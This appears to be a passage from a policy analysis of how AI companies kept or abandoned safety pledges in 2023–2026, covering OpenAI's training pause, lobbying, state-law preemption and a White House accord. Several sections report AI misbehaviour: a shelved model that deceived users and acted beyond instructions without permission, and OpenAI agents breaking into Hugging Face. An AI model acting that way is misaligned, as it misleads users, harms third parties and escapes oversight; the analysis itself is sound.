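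In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026). Zhu's collection, which runs to July 2026, has no later version of the Preparedness Framework.

### A promise to halt meets a dangerous model

The 2025 framework also contains a kind of pause pledge. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI's guideline is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out such capability in Astra, an upcoming model.

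OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI allowed Astra training and testing that met new security requirements, but many other tasks stayed paused.

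Whether this kept the promise depends on whether OpenAI specified the safeguards before restarting work, since the guideline requires a halt until then. The August statement describes stricter isolation of models from the internet and closer monitoring. But in 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical capability, and on 18 August 2026 it was still planning that update. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold, and the company launched GPT-6 Astra that month. Without a dated record of when OpenAI set each safeguard and restarted each task, outsiders can't tell whether it followed its rule or wrote the details as it went along.

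Even so, OpenAI reported that its restraint caused long delays to its research. It estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models used. (This is unrelated to the 20 per cent it promised in 2023.) Its August statement also did not invoke the competitor clause. The company said it slowed down because of the evidence about Astra and because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The framework had a rule for the evidence about Astra, but the break-in had made the danger visible, so the rule alone may not explain the pause.

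### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to introduce the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and gone beyond what users had asked without checking back with them.

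A standing commitment may explain the decision. In its framework, OpenAI promises not to release highly capable models until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it treats deception as evidence that a model's values are unsound. In August the company had said that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But under the framework, OpenAI can rely on other safeguards, such as close monitoring, if it can't show that a model's values are sound. Staff therefore had good grounds to object to the release, although the commitment didn't clearly forbid it.

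OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want a coding assistant that lies to them or uses systems without permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Waiting was also easier because the company had just launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models. The decision still had a downside, because it became public a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

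Fear of regulation could also explain the decision. The Hugging Face break-in had happened two months earlier, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had joined calls for slower development earlier that month, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Releasing a deceptive model straight afterwards would have been embarrassing and might have strengthened the case for a law. But OpenAI confirmed the story only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, so the date of the announcement is poor evidence that the company timed its decision to impress the president.

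Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing when OpenAI made the decision and who argued against it, though the next release offers a partial test. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for an improved model. If OpenAI published both models' results on the same alignment tests, outsiders could see whether the new model met the original standard or the company had lowered it.

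### Comparing the cases

xAI publishes no accounts of its revisions, so it has given no reasons to test against the timing. Zhu's record of Meta's 2026 framework likewise shows what changed but not why. The table therefore leaves out both companies' framework revisions and includes only Meta's earlier exception for military use.

| Date | Promise | What happened | Stated reason | Rivals' moves just before | Political events just before | Best explanation |
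|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI: 20% of secured computing power for alignment | Non-performance | None | Google and Anthropic caught up with GPT-4 | European Parliament passed the AI Act | Competition or drift |
| January 2024 | OpenAI: no military use | Repeal, but weapons ban kept | Clearer rules; some security work fits its mission | No clear trigger | Biden's AI order | Government customers |
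| November 2024 | Meta: no military use of Llama | New exception | Helping the US lead in AI | OpenAI had dropped its ban | US election due the next day | Government customers |
| February 2025 | Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | Repeal, replaced by general principles | Democracies should lead in AI | OpenAI and Anthropic entered defence work | Trump revoked Biden's order | Government customers or competition |
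| April 2025 | OpenAI: safeguards at set capability levels | New condition | Careless rivals limit what its safeguards achieve | DeepSeek released R1 | Trump revoked Biden's order | Competition |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready | Repeal, with conditional promises kept | Pausing alone wouldn't help | No single launch stands out | Pentagon dispute, which began after the first drafts | Competition |
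| August 2026 | OpenAI: halt at Critical capability | At least partly kept | Safeguards must stay ahead of risks | Anthropic's Mythos drew wide attention | Concern over the Hugging Face break-in | Standing commitment and the break-in |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: release only with sufficient safeguards | Kept | Deception and unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI itself had just launched three models | White House meeting due the next day | Commitment, commercial risk or fear of regulation |

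A weaker threat of legislation explains few of these withdrawals. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use and denied computing power to its alignment team while governments were adding rules, and Google's weapons pledge had little to do with preventing a law. The restraint companies showed in 2026 fits the political explanation better, since it came as concern about AI was rising. But the models had become more dangerous by then, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, which could also explain the restraint.

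For Google, government demand and competition are hard to separate because both involved the same contracts. The Pentagon's money was an incentive whatever other companies did, and Google had more to lose by staying out when rivals won contracts. If Google justified the change in internal papers by citing a contract it had lost to a rival, that would be evidence for competition. If it discussed only what the government wanted to buy, demand would be the better explanation.

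### Did later companies copy earlier ones?

The competitor clauses are the best evidence of copying. Anthropic added one in October 2024, OpenAI in April 2025 and Google DeepMind in September 2025. OpenAI states in a footnote to its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy, so OpenAI knew the document that contained the first clause. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses also both require the company to acknowledge something publicly. But OpenAI doesn't cite Anthropic's clause and sets different conditions. OpenAI probably borrowed the idea, though both companies may have come to it separately because they feared the same rivals.

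The same footnote shows that companies copy safeguards as well as exceptions. OpenAI adopted a reporting practice from Anthropic, and it says Meta's framework influenced how it chooses which risks to track. A leading company's retreat may therefore weaken its rivals' policies, but useful safety measures can spread the same way.

The evidence of copying is weaker for military work. OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their bans within thirteen months, and Axios reported that by July 2026 Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, was calling the military work of all the leading American labs a marked change. But the companies were all responding to the same customer, and Google explained its change by citing competition between countries, not OpenAI's or Meta's changes. A company that saw its rivals sell to the Pentagon without losing many staff or customers may have concluded that it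 could do the same, but only internal records could confirm this.

Restraint might spread in a similar way. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 and shelved a model in September, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. OpenAI has also said it will work with other labs on shared standards, and has promised to argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop. Companies in an assurance game would act this way, because each would hold back if it expected the others to. However, Amodei attributed Anthropic's delay to the safeguards its own next models needed, so the order of events is only weak evidence that OpenAI's example influenced Anthropic.

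## Records of industry influence on AI policy

Few of the AI companies' withdrawals look, from their dates alone, like responses to a weaker threat of regulation. But lobbying can work slowly, so a comparison of dates may miss its effect. Interviews, comments to regulators, spending disclosures and the fate of particular bills show more directly how companies have tried to influence AI policy, though they are much better evidence of what companies attempted than of what officials did as a result.

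### What policy experts reported

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, asking which channels of influence mattered most in AI policy. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups or funders, and four with European or British organisations. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

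| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately or at dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university labs and professorships |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details about their models or publicise only flattering ones |
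| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence how journalists cover AI |

Wei and colleagues' examples of agenda-setting include Anthropic's first safety framework and the 2023 White House commitments. Experts worried that companies were using such promises to make their existing practices the starting point for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful.

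Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought the idea made no sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

The counts give the number of interviews in which people treated a channel as important, but firms can use a channel heavily without changing any policy. The interviewer also showed people a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place in early 2024, so they can't show whether industry influence led to the later withdrawals.

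### Who brings evidence to regulators

Comments sent to American agencies are one public record of industry influence on AI policy. Anyone can send a comment when an agency plans a rule on AI or asks for advice. Tran and colleagues found little sign of information capture in such comments, and also measured who supplies the evidence.

They started with 13,698 comments and removed near-copies from mass campaigns and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. A language model then picked out the sources each comment cited. In a test against comments that people had marked by hand, it found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citations, depending on the format. The researchers compared six kinds of commenter while holding the length of the comment constant. Their estimates imply the following numbers of citations in a comment of typical length:

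| Commenter | Expected citations |
|---|---|
| University | 9.6 |
| Civil society group | 9.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Individual | 2.5 |

The differences among the top four groups could be due to chance. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so some of industry's evidence may reach regulators through these associations.

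Commenters of every kind cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55 per cent of these self-citations. Those 38 came from several sectors, and only ten were businesses.

The study does not measure whether comments changed policy, because many of the consultations have not yet led to a rule. It is also limited to federal agencies, whereas the bills that would have bound AI developers were before Congress and state legislatures. Tran and colleagues think industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, media coverage and congressional testimony, but they did not measure any of these.

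Industry can also influence the research that others cite. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines a paper that called for AI policy to rest on science and evidence. Five of that paper's 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had business affiliations that it did not disclose. Its argument may still be right, but a legislator who read it could not take those interests into account.

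### Lobbying and election spending

Lobbying on AI grew quickly after ChatGPT made the technology famous. Cheng and Tanglis, cited by Wei and colleagues, found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023. Industry had hired 85 per cent of them. In the European Union, 77 per cent of the AI meetings that senior Commission members registered that year were with industry.

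OpenAI's declared spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then about $3 million over the same period. These are small sums for such companies. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though much of that went to issues other than AI.

The disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but not whether it supported or opposed them. A company that campaigned for a safety law could therefore file the same form as one that campaigned against it, so lobbying totals alone can't show that the industry was trying to weaken regulation.

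Election spending is easier to interpret. According to cainhillier's *Capitol Hill Climbing*, most of the technology industry's election money goes through super PACs. These groups can raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates if they disclose their donors and don't coordinate with the candidates. AI Accountability Lab reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg have backed such spending to promote industry-friendly policies. Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman support, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety bill who was running for Congress.

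Political spending by AI companies and their executives doesn't all support the same policies. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, and less than two weeks later Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. Elon Musk gave about $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, but he had also publicly backed SB 1047, the strictest of the state safety bills.

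This spending also cannot explain most of the major withdrawals, because they came before Leading the Future existed. Google dropped its limits on military work in February 2025, and OpenAI added its competitor clause that April. Only Anthropic's withdrawal came after the group was formed, and Anthropic was funding the opposing campaign.

### Attempts to override state laws

The clearest effort to reduce the threat of legislation has been the campaign to stop American states from regulating AI. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies receive protection from state AI laws in exchange for voluntarily working with the federal government. OpenAI loosened its own safety framework the next month, though Congress had not granted that protection.

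In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz supported a Senate version that tied the restriction to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate removed the restriction by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted to remove it once its defeat was certain, according to RegTech Africa's *U.S. Senate Overwhelmingly Rejects Cruz-Led Bid to Preempt State AI Laws*. The campaign group Public Citizen said the provision had "Big Tech's money and lobbyists all over it".

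Supporters tried again in late 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed again. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, though AI Accountability Lab describes this one as a ban on state regulation. New York's governor signed that state's AI safety law the same month.

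These attempts are good evidence that parts of the industry and its allies wanted to remove binding rules, but weaker evidence of capture, because the most ambitious ones failed. They may still have discouraged some states from passing laws, but showing this would require evidence about bills that legislators abandoned or never wrote.

### The accord and the blocked bill

A federal law briefly looked possible in September 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that an Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warnings had prompted some lawmakers to act. Gold's sources thought only one bill had a chance before 2027, a joint effort by Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. Five days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described agreement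 as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation.

On 29 September, events unfolded in this order:

- **Early morning.** Cruz and Klobuchar said that their talks had stalled and that no committee would act on a bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
- **On the Senate floor.** The Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a separate safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Cruz objected, which blocked it.
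- **At the White House.** Trump had lunch with AI executives. Afterwards Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, praised the industry's "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation.
- **Later that day.** The White House released the accord, which six companies had signed.

Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports these terms and gives the fullest account of the day.

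The accord's internal controls, outside audits and board oversight address some of the same matters, but the accord specifies no penalty. Deutscher notes that the six signatories had already adopted several of these practices, so signing may have cost them little. Under the keep-or-withdraw inequality, an inexpensive pledge can be worth keeping even if its political effect is small. If the accord cost a developer an extra $400,000 a year and a law would cost it $40 million, the developer would break even if the accord cut the chance of that law by one percentage point.

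No published account of the day shows that the accord or the companies caused Cruz's objection. Cruz said that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, that independent judges should have a role, and that Congress should not act hastily. Cruz also wanted federal standards to address the "patchwork" of state laws and described AI as a race with China. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study had heard companies make the same argument about China, but a senator could hold that view without being lobbied.

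The order of events doesn't support a simple link either. The bipartisan talks had stalled before the lunch, and Cruz objected before the White House released the accord. But the meeting was expected, and senators may have known roughly what the companies would sign. Warner's request for unanimous consent could also easily have failed without any accord, because a single objection blocks such a request. For the same reason, its failure doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

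When asked about legislation, House Speaker Johnson pointed to what the companies had agreed to do. His answer is the best evidence that a voluntary promise weakened the case for a law that day. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance likewise praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But the administration and the party leadership had opposed regulation for some time, so both men might have taken the same positions without the accord.

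The signatories and the White House disagreed about what the accord had achieved. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, and Amodei called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing huge IPOs would restrain themselves voluntarily.

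Two days later, after the Senate had left Washington, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill. He expected Congress to stay away until after the election on 3 November, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

### Laws that passed and companies that asked for more

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on advanced AI despite federal pressure not to, which would be hard to explain if the AI industry controlled policy. In May 2026 the federal government expanded its testing of AI models, which began in 2024 under voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Participation remained voluntary, and the administration continued to oppose strict regulation.

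Some companies supported these measures. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026, wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass all three state laws. Amodei described them as transparency laws and said it was time for stricter ones. Anthropic's proposal would:

- require a qualified third party to test models above a certain amount of computing power for four risks, namely cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three;
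- let the government block or deter the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks;
- require developers to secure their model weights and promptly report serious incidents.

Sceptics have several explanations for such requests. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a former congressional staffer, suggested that a large company might want its existing practices written into law because it would then have little new to do while its competitors had to catch up. The study also reports that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Dickinson says that lawmakers who know they don't understand a technology turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have an interest in the answer. This concern applies directly to Anthropic, which wrote its own legislative proposal and promised substantial funding to support it.

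The details of the proposal give some reason to doubt that Anthropic is trying to keep competitors out. Anthropic already tests its models, but it has never let an outsider veto a release. The proposed law would let the government block Anthropic's own products, a power that a company seeking only to burden its rivals would have no reason to include. Developers below the computing threshold would also be exempt from the testing requirement, at least until ordinary models grew large enough to cross it. Ball notes that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers, which makes it less likely that a call for new rules is meant to exclude competitors.

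The effect of a testing law would depend heavily on who does the testing. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. A private tester that wanted repeat business from the companies it examined would have a reason to be lenient, which could make a strict law weak in practice. Ball also warns that other industries threatened by AI, such as law, medicine and the media, could put pressure on a central AI regulator, so excluding AI companies from the process would not remove the risk of capture.

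Anthropic's request for a law is consistent with both the assurance game and self-interest, since a law would bind its rivals too. Amodei said the company did not ask sooner because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so early rules might have missed them. That is plausible, but the delay also spared Anthropic from strict rules while it was growing. How Anthropic acts when a strict bill is close to passing will be better evidence of its motives than an essay.

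### How far the capture explanation gets

The first four steps in the table below come from Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. To explain a withdrawal, an investigator also has to show that the company dropped its promise because the threat of law had weakened. The record supports some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | Best evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the public interest | The stated aims of the safety bills | Agreement that the strictest bills would have served those aims |
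| Policy moved away from it | Failure of SB 1047 in California and of Warner's bill in the Senate | A consistent pattern, since three states passed laws and the Senate protected states' power to pass them |
| Industry intended this | Lobbying against SB 1047, OpenAI's request for relief from state laws, Leading the Future | A united industry, since Anthropic spent money on the other side |
| Industry caused it | Little beyond timing and access | Evidence that officials would otherwise have decided differently |
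| The company then withdrew its promise for this reason | Anthropic's reference to an anti-regulatory climate | Internal papers that connect a particular promise to the chance of a law |

The closest match to the predicted order came in autumn 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. About two weeks later, Anthropic published the first version of its policy with a competitor clause. But Anthropic had told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company had also probably drafted the clause before the veto, since two weeks is very little time to rewrite a policy and get board approval. It might have expected a veto, but no public evidence shows that this influenced the text.

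OpenAI revised its safety commitments in April 2025, after it had campaigned against SB 1047, Trump had repealed the previous administration's AI order, and OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws. This timing is consistent with a weaker threat of regulation causing the revision, and OpenAI had itself lobbied against regulation. However, the federal order had never required the safeguards that OpenAI made conditional, and the release of DeepSeek's new model better explains why the condition concerned competitors. If a weaker threat of regulation had been the main cause, OpenAI should have restored its unconditional promise when the Senate rejected the ban on state laws that July, but it did not.

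Anthropic's change in February 2026 fits a different route, in which a weak law lowers the standard for voluntary promises. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's later law, SB 53, mainly requires developers to publish policies and reports. It took effect in January 2026, and the next month Anthropic expanded its reporting and dropped its promise to pause, which no statute required. This pattern suggests a link, but work on the new policy began in early 2025, well before SB 53 passed. Tying the change to industry influence would also require evidence that industry pressure was the reason California settled for the weaker law.

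This case also raises the possibility that one company's lobbying can undermine another's pledge. Anthropic blamed its withdrawal on a political climate that other firms had spent heavily to create, so capture could contribute to a withdrawal by a company that had opposed it. Testing this would require records showing that the other firms' lobbying changed officials' decisions and that those decisions led Anthropic's board to give up on strict regulation.

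The changes that OpenAI, Meta and Google made to their military policies don't fit this kind of capture, because no likely law would have banned the work they decided to allow.
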